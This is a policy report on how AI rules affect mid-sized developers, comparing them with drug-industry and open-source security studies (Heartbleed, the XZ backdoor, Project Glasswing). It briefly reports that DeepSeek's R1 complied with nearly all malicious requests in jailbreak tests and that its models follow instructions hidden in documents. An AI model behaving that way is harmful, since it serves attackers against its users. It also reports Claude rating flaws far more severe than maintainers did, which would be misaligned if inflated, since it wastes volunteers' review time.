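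There is little sign so far that AI regulation has thinned the middle tier. Inflection and Adept lost their leading staff before the EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Character.AI made its deal within days of that date, a year before the duties for general-purpose models began, and California's law came later still. Investors may have expected regulation and held back earlier, but these deals are mostly attributed to the cost of staying competitive. The middle tier has thinned most in the United States, where such rules came late, while Mistral has grown under EU rules. Mistral's growth is weak evidence, though, because it is only one company and has had so much political support.

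The risk of damage in the EU could grow, because its compute threshold is fixed while training runs get bigger. The safety chapter's drafters warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10^25 operations, including many well behind the frontier. Duties meant for OpenAI and Google would then apply to mid-sized developers. The drafters urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers challenge the presumption quickly, or take capabilities into account.

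The evidence is better for the opposite danger, that capable developers escape the rules. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model on which R1 is based, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The extra training that produced R1 probably didn't triple the total. Yet R1-0528 complied with nearly all malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak tests. Compute is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can misuse a model, and more efficient training will make it less informative about capability too.

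California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold. SB 53 is much lighter, so he may have thought the gap in coverage mattered less, but the law still leaves out smaller models.

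Graduated duties, which increase in steps or continuously as a developer grows, are meant to reduce both risks. In the example above, the compliance cost could rise evenly from nothing at $500 million of revenue to $5 million at $1 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue would then bring ten cents of profit and one cent of compliance cost, so a developer would never gain financially by staying small. Developers would also learn basic routines, such as reporting incidents and recording test results, before they had to meet the full set of duties. SB 53 already has two tiers of duties, though the jump between them is steep.

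The main objection to tying duties to revenue is that danger doesn't rise with revenue. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has sales of only $200 million. The smaller companies that would get lighter duties also often have weaker safeguards and publish weights that nobody can withdraw. Some tests can't be scaled down to fit a smaller budget, because a team that can afford two biologists instead of nine may miss the problem. If the duties rise in steps, each step creates another threshold that companies have a reason to stay under.

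This objection is persuasive for severe-risk tests but much less so for paperwork. A sensible law would scale report length, registration fees and fines to a company's size, and base the duty to test on what its model can do. Starting with cheap preliminary tests, as METR's sample policy for weaker developers does, could keep the cost down. If a mid-sized developer can't afford the expensive tests, a government institute could run or pay for them, as CAISI already does for some models with published weights. The EU's Code comes fairly close to this arrangement, but its presumption that a model is dangerous still depends on compute.

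California could move in the same direction. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made the attorney general alert legislators if less well-resourced developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk. The final version instead directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can propose criteria based on capabilities, which could extend the law to a developer with a dangerous model and modest sales, but only the legislature can adopt them.

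## Drug and biotech studies that compare companies by size

American drug law bases testing requirements on the product, so a biotech company with 100 employees has to prove as much about a new drug as Pfizer does. The industry has a few giants, thousands of small companies and many in between, and researchers have compared them by size for decades. These researchers have found that the largest companies follow disclosure rules much better than the rest, but they have found little sign that mid-sized companies are especially careful.

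### How drugs reach the market, and how AI differs

A company first gives a new drug to a small number of people to check that it is safe (Phase I), then looks for signs that it works in patients (Phase II), and then runs large trials to confirm the benefit (Phase III). It can sell the drug in the United States only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Biotech start-ups often discover a drug and take it through the early trials. They then license it to a large company or sell themselves to one, because large companies can pay for the late trials and already have sales staff.

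Three differences limit comparisons with AI. An American or European AI developer, unlike a drug maker, can release a model without a regulator's approval. People harmed by a drug can sue its maker under long-established law, while courts have decided few cases about harm from AI models. A drug trial tests one product at set doses for a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, and anyone can modify it once its weights are public.

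The need for approval matters most because it forces even the smallest drug company to run serious trials. The amount of testing these companies do is therefore a poor guide to what AI developers would do voluntarily. The duty to publish trial results is more like AI laws such as California's SB 53. A company can fail to publish and still sell its drugs, and the FDA has done little to enforce the duty.

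### Who publishes trial results

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of most American drug trials after Phase I to post the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's main completion date. The sponsor is the organisation that starts and controls the trial. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were clearly due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and late for another 23%.

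The table divides these trials into four groups by how many trials the sponsor had registered, which is a rough measure of its size.

| Trials registered by the sponsor | Trials due | Results posted at all | Results posted on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1,128 | 40% | 21% |
| 13–219 | 1,119 | 54% | 32% |
| 221–910 | 1,004 | 76% | 49% |
| 925–3,276 | 958 | 91% | 66% |

Many mid-sized drug companies would probably fall in the second group. After adjusting for sponsor type, trial phase and other differences, that group's odds of posting on time were about 1.8 times those of the smallest sponsors, and the top group's odds were nearly 12 times those of the smallest.

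These groups mix companies with universities and hospitals, and running many trials isn't enough by itself to ensure that a sponsor posts results on time. Six large drug companies had more than 30 trials due, and each posted at least 93% of its results on time. The Mayo Clinic, with a similar number due, posted 21% on time, and the University of California, San Francisco posted 16%. But the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering posted 92% on time, so a non-profit sponsor can do well.

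In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, who then ran the agency's drug centre, suggested that large companies do better than medical schools at reporting trials because they have departments for dealing with regulators. The same explanation could apply to small companies, which have fewer trials to spread the cost of specialist staff across.

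Two other sources compare companies more directly. According to Thomas Wicks of Citeline, a firm that sells help with disclosure, companies with at least 100 registered trials complied with the law for more than 98% of their trials on average in July 2024, while those with fewer complied for less than 65%. The lower figure may mostly reflect very small companies, since more than 1,000 companies had registered five or fewer trials. TranspariMED's *Most clinical trials run by small companies are missing results* (2019) reports on medium-sized companies separately. In the United States, small companies had failed to post results for 72% of the trials covered by the law, and even medium-sized companies did worse than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. However, TranspariMED got these figures from Wicks and did not check them, so the two sources are not independent.

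*Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies* (Axson, Mello and colleagues, 2021) graded 42 companies on the trials behind 62 drugs that the FDA approved in 2016 and 2017. Seventeen of the companies were classed as large because they were among the 20 with the highest stock-market value. Each company's score was the average of three parts: whether it had published the results of its trials in patients, followed the 2007 law, and let outside researchers request its data.

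The median score was 96% for large companies and 59% for the rest. Every large company scored at least 80%, but only two of the others did. The medians were 100% and 57% for following the law, and 100% and 20% for sharing data. There was no significant gap in publishing the results of trials in patients, where both medians were 100%. Companies may have a commercial reason to publish those results, because doctors want to see them before prescribing a new drug.

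Axson and colleagues used only two size classes, so they couldn't compare mid-sized companies with small ones, but some individual scores offer weak evidence. Regeneron and BioMarin, two established biotech companies that already sold several drugs, scored 53% and 13%. Ultragenyx, Radius, Portola and Puma, which were each launching their first drug, scored between 73% and 87%. BioMarin's score is based on a single trial, and Regeneron may have lost marks for trials that its partner Sanofi ran. Still, these scores don't support the idea that companies become more open as soon as they reach a moderate size.

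Fear of fines can't easily explain why large companies do better at reporting trial results. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results* reports that the FDA's website also showed none in the past five years. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its analysis found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law still had no results. DeVito and colleagues put the figure at 36% in 2019, using a different method.

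The size gap in reporting probably carries over to AI, because it arose under conditions much like those AI developers face under disclosure laws. Companies of every size had the same duties, approval did not depend on meeting them, and enforcement was weak. So a mid-sized AI developer would probably disclose less than a giant even if the law required the same of both. But this also counts against the claim that a missing middle tier would harm compliance. If mid-sized developers behave like medium-sized drug companies, fewer companies would obey the rules in an industry without them, but a higher share of the remaining companies would.

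### What stricter approval rules did to smaller companies

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug companies in 1962 to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how FDA regulation affected American companies of different sizes, with size measured by research spending. Research productivity was also changing for other reasons, so the paper used trends in Britain to estimate what would have happened without the American rules.

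Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. A large company can gain even from a rule that makes its own research less productive. If it loses a tenth of its new drugs but competitors with a quarter of its market leave, it may well gain overall.

Britain also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s. If those rules reduced productivity there, the comparison understates the effect of the American rules. The estimates don't show how many of the lost drugs would have been useless or dangerous, so a fall in productivity did not necessarily hurt patients.

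Approval rules did not permanently drive out smaller companies, though. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tracked drug projects from more than 4,000 companies over 25 years. According to Axson and colleagues, large companies sponsor only about half of the new drugs approved each year. Small companies can survive because the most expensive trials come last. A start-up can patent a drug, pay for the early trials and let a richer company run the late ones.

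An AI developer that wants its own base model can't divide the work this way, because the most expensive stage, pre-training, comes first. Open-weight models reverse the order by letting small projects build on a base model that a richer developer paid for, but this doesn't help a mid-sized company that trains its own models.

Thomas's result would matter most if governments began to require approval before an AI model's release. Current AI laws mostly require documents and, in some cases, tests that the developer runs itself, which cost far less than years of clinical trials. The fate of small drug companies in the 1960s is therefore poor evidence against SB 53. An AI approval system that cost every developer the same amount could considerably reduce the number of mid-sized developers, and the largest developers might welcome it.

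### How openness spread among drug companies

The argument about norm diffusion is that mid-sized companies adapt the giants' practices and pass them on to smaller ones. The closest evidence from the drug industry concerns public promises to disclose trial data. Baronikova, Purvis and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency*, searched the websites of the 50 drug companies with the highest sales in 2015. Of the 30 that belonged to the industry's main European or American trade association, 26 had published such a promise, while none of the other 20 companies had.

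The associations included 23 of the 25 largest companies but only seven of the next 25. So at least 19 of the largest 25 had made a promise, compared with at most seven of the next 25. AI developers' safety scores followed the same pattern. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was the best predictor of a developer's score, and all its members were very large companies.

Some of the researchers worked for the drug company Shire, and others for a consultancy with drug companies as clients, but anyone can check which websites carry a promise. It is harder to know whether the associations caused their members to make one, because companies that already planned to disclose their data may have been more willing to join. A company on this list could have sales of more than $1 billion, so even those in the lower half were much bigger than most mid-sized AI developers.

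Public grading may have improved data sharing more than imitation between companies did. Axson and colleagues' study was part of the Good Pharma Scorecard, which has graded large companies since 2015. Large companies' median score for data sharing rose from 80% for drugs approved in 2015 to 100% for those approved in 2017. Before publishing the latest scores, the researchers gave each company at least 30 days to correct errors and improve its data-sharing policy. Four companies improved their policies. Radius, one of the smaller companies, raised its score from 20% to 80% by adding a policy to its website.

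Radius only needed somebody to point out what was missing, not a mid-sized company to adapt the policy first, and the fix was easy. However, 94% of large companies responded to the researchers, compared with only 21% of the others. This was the first year the scorecard included smaller companies, so the largest had already had several years to get used to it. Some of the gap between large and smaller companies may therefore close if the grading continues.

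This finding should carry over from drugs to AI fairly well, because a company can publish a policy without any regulator's approval. It is less useful for expensive practices. A scorecard could quickly lead an AI developer with 200 staff to publish a contact address for reporting dangerous behaviour, but not to pay for a $600,000 evaluation.

Axson and colleagues found that large companies often inherited their transparency failings from smaller partners. AstraZeneca, for example, lost marks for a trial run by Acerta, a biotech company in which it held a majority stake. The researchers suggested that large companies check a smaller company's record before a deal and ask it to fix any problems. Wicks warns that missing trial results can delay or stop an acquisition.

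Checks like these give small drug companies that hope to attract a buyer a reason to keep their records in order. AI start-ups may have less reason to do so if the likely deal is a reverse acquihire, because the buyer doesn't take on the company itself. But a giant that puts a smaller developer's model into its own products inherits the model's weaknesses, so it has a reason to demand the test results first.

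### Companies with only one drug to sell

A company may test its product properly and then ignore a disappointing result. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, looked for this by comparing established drug companies with "early stage" ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. Their sample was 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies.

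The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, even when stopping would have been better for shareholders.

Suppose, for example, that a drug has a 10% chance of earning $500 million, and the remaining trials cost $80 million. Continuing would lose the company $30 million on average, so its shareholders would prefer to stop. If the company has ten other drugs, its managers can move the staff and money to a better one. If this is its only drug, the managers may lose their jobs if they stop, and they risk little of their own money by continuing.

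The pattern was stronger in early-stage companies with a lot of cash. The money seems to have let managers keep working on a weak drug for longer, though it might have been expected to make them more relaxed about dropping one. The study covers only cancer drugs and has no separate category for mid-sized companies. It is also uncertain whether small companies' drugs are worse in general. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) reviews earlier studies, which disagree about whether drugs a company licensed from others fail more often than those it developed itself.

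AI developers probably have the same incentive, but its strength is uncertain. A developer with a single flagship model has more to lose from shelving it than Google does, and based on Guedj and Scharfstein's evidence, raising €3 billion wouldn't necessarily make Mistral more willing to shelve one. But an AI developer can often retrain a model within months, so a bad test result rarely threatens the whole company the way the failure of its only drug threatens a biotech company.

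On the other hand, the lack of an approval system for AI could make ignoring bad results more harmful. Most of the weak cancer drugs failed in later trials and never reached the market, so the harm fell mainly on investors and trial patients. An AI developer that ignores a worrying test can release the model to everybody the next day. The drug study measured how promising a drug was, not how dangerous, but an executive who explains away evidence that a product doesn't work might also explain away evidence that it isn't safe. This is a reason to doubt that mid-sized developers would act on their own evaluations, even if they could afford them.

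### Contract research organisations

Many drug companies hire contract research organisations (CROs) to run some or all of their trials. CROs recruit hospitals, monitor the work and collect the data. *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* describes this as common practice, intended to help companies meet regulatory standards and run trials smoothly. A CRO spreads the cost of trained staff and computer systems over many clients, so a biotech company with 40 employees can test a drug in a dozen countries without opening offices there.

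Small companies hire contract research organizations (CROs) because they have few trial staff of their own, and large companies hire them because their own workload rises and falls. Some CROs depend more on small clients than others. Medpace depends on small biotech companies for most of its work, while larger CROs such as IQVIA and ICON also do much of their work for large drug companies.

A survey of a different service also suggests that outsourcing doesn't depend on small or mid-sized clients. *Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests* covers medical-information teams at 35 companies, which answer questions about their drugs. Large companies used an average of 35 outside staff, small ones nine and mid-sized ones five. "Small" meant revenue below $10 billion, so these companies are very large by the standards of AI start-ups. But if trials follow the same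 pattern, most of a shared service's income could come from the largest companies.

Contract research organizations (CROs) have a conflict of interest, because the company whose drug they are testing pays them. In the early 2000s, for example, Aventis hired a CRO, PPD, to monitor a trial of its antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients. A doctor at one site invented data and later went to prison. A former PPD employee told Congress in 2008 that PPD had seen warning signs at the site and that Aventis knew of them. Aventis, which had submitted the trial's results to the FDA, said it had not suspected fraud.

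The Ketek case shows that a contractor can notice a problem without being able to make its client act. One scandal doesn't show that outsourced trials are worse on average than trials a company runs itself, and a drug company's employees also have reasons to keep quiet. In the Ketek case, FDA inspectors visited the site and uncovered the problems. A drug company can also transfer legal duties to a CRO in writing, and the FDA can then hold the CRO to them.

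AI evaluators have much less support of this kind. METR or Apollo can report a concern to a developer, but in the United States no regulator has to approve the model or inspect the evaluation. Their work is also harder to standardise, because they often have to invent the test, whereas a CRO follows a written plan setting out in advance what to measure, in how many patients and for how long. Hiring more contractors would not by itself give AI the kind of outside testing that drugs receive.

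Contract research organizations (CROs) are good evidence that companies too small to run large tests can buy them from a shared supplier. This weakens the argument that evaluation capacity depends on mid-sized developers having their own testers. But approval rules and liability give drug companies a reason to buy those tests, and mid-sized AI developers mostly lack such a reason.

### Killer acquisitions

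Large drug companies sometimes buy a smaller company to shut down its work. Cunningham and colleagues call these deals "killer acquisitions". Their example is Questcor, which sold Acthar, the only drug of its type in the United States. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor, and then did not develop it.

Suppose a start-up's new drug would bring in $60 million a year, $50 million of it from patients who now use a giant's older drug. Developing and selling the new drug would cost the equivalent of $30 million a year, so the start-up would make $30 million a year. If the giant owned the new drug, it would gain only $10 million a year in new sales, which wouldn't cover the cost, so it would rather shelve the drug. But it would lose $50 million a year if the start-up succeeded. Both companies would therefore be better off if the giant bought the start-up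 for a price worth between $30 million and $50 million a year and shelved the drug.

To find out how often this happens, Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects before and after changes of ownership. They counted a deal as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or drug project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after overlapping deals than after other acquisitions. The drop was concentrated in cases where few similar drugs existed and the buyer's patent had many years left, which is when a buyer has the most to protect.

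Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the American competition authorities. Buyers were much more likely to drop the projects they acquired in those deals, which suggests that some were avoiding scrutiny. The researchers conservatively estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

The researchers tested several innocent reasons a buyer might have for ending a project. Buyers keeping only the best of a company's drugs can't fully explain the result, because it also held for companies that had just one. Overlapping projects showed no decline before the sale, which suggests that buyers weren't rescuing assets from companies already in trouble. Buyers also don't seem to have wanted the scientists more than the drug, since only 22% of the acquired companies' inventors ended up working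 for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards.

The finding about scientists is the most relevant to safety employment, but it applies poorly to AI. In a reverse acquihire the buyer wants the staff, and most of Inflection's went to Microsoft. If AI deals worked like drug deals, most of a purchased developer's safety researchers would end up somewhere other than the giant, and the field might keep more independent voices than people fear. Drug inventors are also not safety researchers, and none of these drug studies counted safety staff. The drug industry therefore offers weaker evidence for the claim about employment than for the other three claims.

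Giant AI labs should also have a motive to shelve competing products, since each already has its own chatbot. The motive is probably weaker than in drugs at present, because AI customers have many models to choose from and switch easily, and no patent protects a chatbot from rivals the way Acthar's position protected Questcor. A company that buys a developer also can't withdraw weights the developer has already published, although it can prevent a next version. The danger would grow if only two or three strong developers remained.

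Even in the drug industry, the overall effect of killer acquisitions is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ending them would increase the rate at which companies develop drug projects by more than 4%. But the chance of selling to a large company encourages people to start new ones. If governments blocked every purchase of a mid-sized AI developer, more existing developers would stay independent for a while, but investors might fund fewer new ones.

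## Software security: cases and surveys

Ordinary software resembles AI more than drugs do, because companies can release it without a regulator's approval. It already has the structure people fear in AI. Some of the world's largest companies build their products on open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change, and a few volunteers maintain much of it. Two failures, ten years apart, show how this arrangement can go wrong.

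### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that websites use to protect passwords and card numbers. One feature lets a computer check that its connection to a server is still open by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for it back. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student, made a mistake in this feature. He forgot to check the size of the message, as The Register (2014) explained. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, including passwords. Seggelmann was an unpaid volunteer, and a British consultant approved his update, according to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014).

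OpenSSL released the flawed code in March 2012, but the flaw became public only in April 2014. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that by then it exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular websites that used this kind of encryption. An engineer at Google and a small Finnish security company, Codenomicon, had found it independently. Finding the flaw therefore required someone to look for it, but not the resources of a very large company.

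The OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code. OpenSSL's foundation also sold consulting, but never took in more than $1 million a year. Its fundraiser, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, wanted at least six full-time developers who didn't have to "hustle commercial work". The magazine counted one full-time developer, while Walden counted none. Every company that used OpenSSL benefited from its upkeep whether or not it paid, so each could leave the others to pay.

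### What the companies paid for afterwards

In the week after the announcement, about 200 people gave OpenSSL roughly $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10, according to a post by the fundraiser reproduced in *Economics of Free Software* (2014). Much more money came from large companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and eight others backed the Core Infrastructure Initiative, described in the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and other donations paid for two more developers.

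The money made a large difference. Walden found that the number of code changes per month had roughly tripled by the end of 2016. The project began to require a second person to review every change, and later two. Developers simplified the code and wrote many more automated tests. Most of these improvements were still in place when the study ended in 2019. However, the study covers a single, very famous project.

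Reported flaws in OpenSSL rose from four per year before Heartbleed to about 30 per year between 2014 and 2016, then fell to about seven. Of the 91 flaws found in those three years, 86 were in code written before Heartbleed. Walden concluded that a low number of known flaws may only mean that nobody is looking for them. Similarly, an AI developer that reports no dangerous capabilities may not have looked for them.

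Support for the thousands of other projects was patchier. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) describes how the initiative and several similar efforts merged into OpenSSF in August 2020. Two years later OpenSSF published a plan that needed about $150 million over two years, but initial pledges came to just over $30 million, according to its *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* (2022). Google made its own version of OpenSSL, BoringSSL. A company that can do this protects its own products, but then has less reason to pay for the version everyone else uses.

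### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a small set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 software packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the free operating system Linux. One man, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils.

In late 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to XZ. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) traces what followed. From early 2022 other accounts, probably controlled by the same attacker, kept complaining that XZ's maintainer, Collin, was too slow and urging him to accept help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". By early 2023 Jia Tan was a co-maintainer who could change the code directly, and in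 January 2024 Jia Tan took control of the project's website.

The next month, Jia Tan hid a backdoor inside files that looked like test data. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that it would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes contained malicious code, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), and the rest looked like the work of a keen volunteer.

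Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Debian went back to an older version of the affected software on 28 March. The next day Red Hat, which sells another Linux distribution, confirmed that the backdoor had reached Fedora, its community edition. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

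Heartbleed was an accident that nobody had time to notice. In the XZ case, the attacker exploited Collin's lack of time by offering to help him. Ten years of corporate funding after Heartbleed had not given XZ a second trustworthy maintainer. A paid colleague might have made Collin less dependent on a stranger, but requiring two people to approve each change would have done little once one of them was the attacker.

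### What maintainers and firms report

Surveys suggest that Collin's position was common. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to meet security standards on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers for its *2024 State of the Open Source Maintainer Report*. Sixty percent received no pay for the work, and the same share had quit or thought about quitting. Maintainers spent an average of 11% of their time on security, up from 4% in 2021. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift had a commercial interest in that result, and well-run projects may also find it easier to attract money.

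The *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey* covers an earlier survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, which drew nearly 1,200 responses. Almost half of the respondents had an employer who paid them to contribute, yet they gave only about 2% of their time to security, and many said they didn't want to give it more. So paying contributors may not be enough unless whoever pays them also asks for security work.

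The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* questioned 2,000 businesses and reported the results by size of firm. The table shows the share that had taken each precaution.

| Precaution | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed their cyber risks in the past year | 31% | 63% | 72% |
| Had a formal plan for responding to incidents | 22% | 55% | 73% |
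| Reviewed risks from immediate suppliers | 11% | 28% | 48% |

Most British businesses have fewer than ten staff, so the first column mainly describes very small firms. On the first two precautions, medium-sized firms were much closer to large ones than to the average. This is better evidence for a careful middle tier than the drug studies offered. But the firms reported on themselves, and most of these precautions protect the firm that takes them. Checking suppliers is more like the work the middle tier is supposed to do in AI, and medium-sized firms were further behind large ones on that precaution.

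The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the phrase "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. *The Many Faces of the Security Poverty Line* (Farris, 2026) dates the phrase to 2011. Nather argued that money is only part of the problem. An organisation may also lack the expertise to choose the right defences, the ability to put them in place, or the influence to make a supplier fix a faulty product. A dentist with three computers, for example, can't get Microsoft to change Windows.

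Small open-weight projects similarly lack the resources to test for severe risks. A $600,000 grant could buy one deep evaluation, but a volunteer group might have nobody who could interpret the results or retrain the model. Mid-sized developers probably have the expertise and ability, but judging by Mistral's record, some lack the will.

### Distributors as go-betweens

Linux distributors come closest to the go-betweens in the argument about norm diffusion. A distributor collects thousands of programs that other people wrote, checks that they work together, publishes them as one system and sends out fixes for years. Its engineers often adapt fixes to older versions, so that a hospital, for example, can stay safe without replacing all its software. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, does this with roughly 1,000 staff, while Debian relies mostly on volunteers and Red Hat belongs to IBM. The work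 therefore suits a mid-sized company, though other kinds of organization can also do it.

In both cases the distributors were better at delivering fixes than at finding flaws. Red Hat, Canonical and Debian all shipped the faulty OpenSSL code without noticing the flaw, then released a fix almost as soon as it became public. Customers still had to install the fix. Walden cites a finding that the 100 most popular websites were safe within 48 hours, while less popular ones took longer.

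In the XZ case, the distributors both created part of the danger and contained it. The backdoor could reach the login program only because several distributors had modified that program to load XZ's code. But distributors test new versions for months before putting them into the editions most customers run, and the backdoor was still in test editions when Freund found it.

No company appears to promise to test each new open-weight model for severe risks and keep supplying safer versions for years, though some do parts of this work. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code. Red Hat publishes versions of popular open models that it has tested for speed and accuracy. In 2025 Microsoft released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further, partly to make it safer.

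There may be a market for such a promise. Government testers found that DeepSeek's models are vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in documents, so a bank that runs AI agents on a Chinese open-weight model has good reason to pay for a version that ignores them. A mid-sized developer would be well placed to supply one, as would IBM, because it knows how to train models and already sells to banks. This service hardly exists yet, but if the middle tier disappeared, customers would lose some of its likely suppliers.

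### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It puts most duties on manufacturers, but creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that look after open-source code. The act's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. A foundation that supports a widely used library could qualify.

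A steward has to:

- write down a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of flaws and voluntary reporting;
- cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the act, when they ask;
- report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents in the systems it runs for the project, as the Linux Foundation's *Step 3* explains.

If a steward breaks these rules, the authorities must require it to correct the violation, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, but the act exempts stewards from fines. Some of the act's provisions took effect in September 2026 and the rest will follow in December 2027, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026).

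The act would hardly have affected XZ. The European Commission explains that supplying free software doesn't count as commercial activity if its maker earns nothing from it. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* adds that not every project needs a steward. Collin, a private individual who maintained XZ as a hobby, would have had no duties and no right to help. Exempting him was probably sensible, because duties could have driven him to quit, much as data-protection law seems to have driven out many apps. The act tries to help such projects by placing duties on manufacturers instead. A manufacturer that uses open-source code must check it with due care, report any flaw it finds to whoever maintains the code, and share any fix it has written.

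That last duty would be a useful model for AI, because it would require a large company that builds on a small developer's weights to report its test findings to that developer. The steward category is harder to apply to AI. A steward handles flaws that let attackers into a system, and has no duty to check whether the system could help its own user make a weapon.

### Finders and fixers in 2026

Since April 2026, Project Glasswing has tested the relationship between giants and volunteers on a much larger scale. Anthropic uses its Mythos models to search important software for flaws and gives selected companies access to do the same. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, which stood as follows on 2 November.

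| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Finding flaws is now easier than checking and fixing them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on people to check what its models find. Its outside reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 flaws by November, but fewer than a third of those had reached maintainers through this review. The company sent most of its reports directly to maintainers, without the same independent check.

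VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a much lower number of fixes. Its figures, as reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), are 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months.

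*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of both sets of figures, found that the two sides were counting different things. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The slowdown VulnCheck saw also looks like a delay in updating records. An earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives Anthropic's own total of patched flaws in early September as 421, so that total grew by 208 in those two months, not 15. Even so, the number of reported flaws grew by nearly 2,800 over the same period. Many of those reports were only weeks old by November, and some were false alarms, so the final share of flaws patched should be higher than 12%. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells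 data about flaws.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that some software maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. By November, the maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool that many programs use, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Volunteers who review wrong or exaggerated reports have less time to write fixes.

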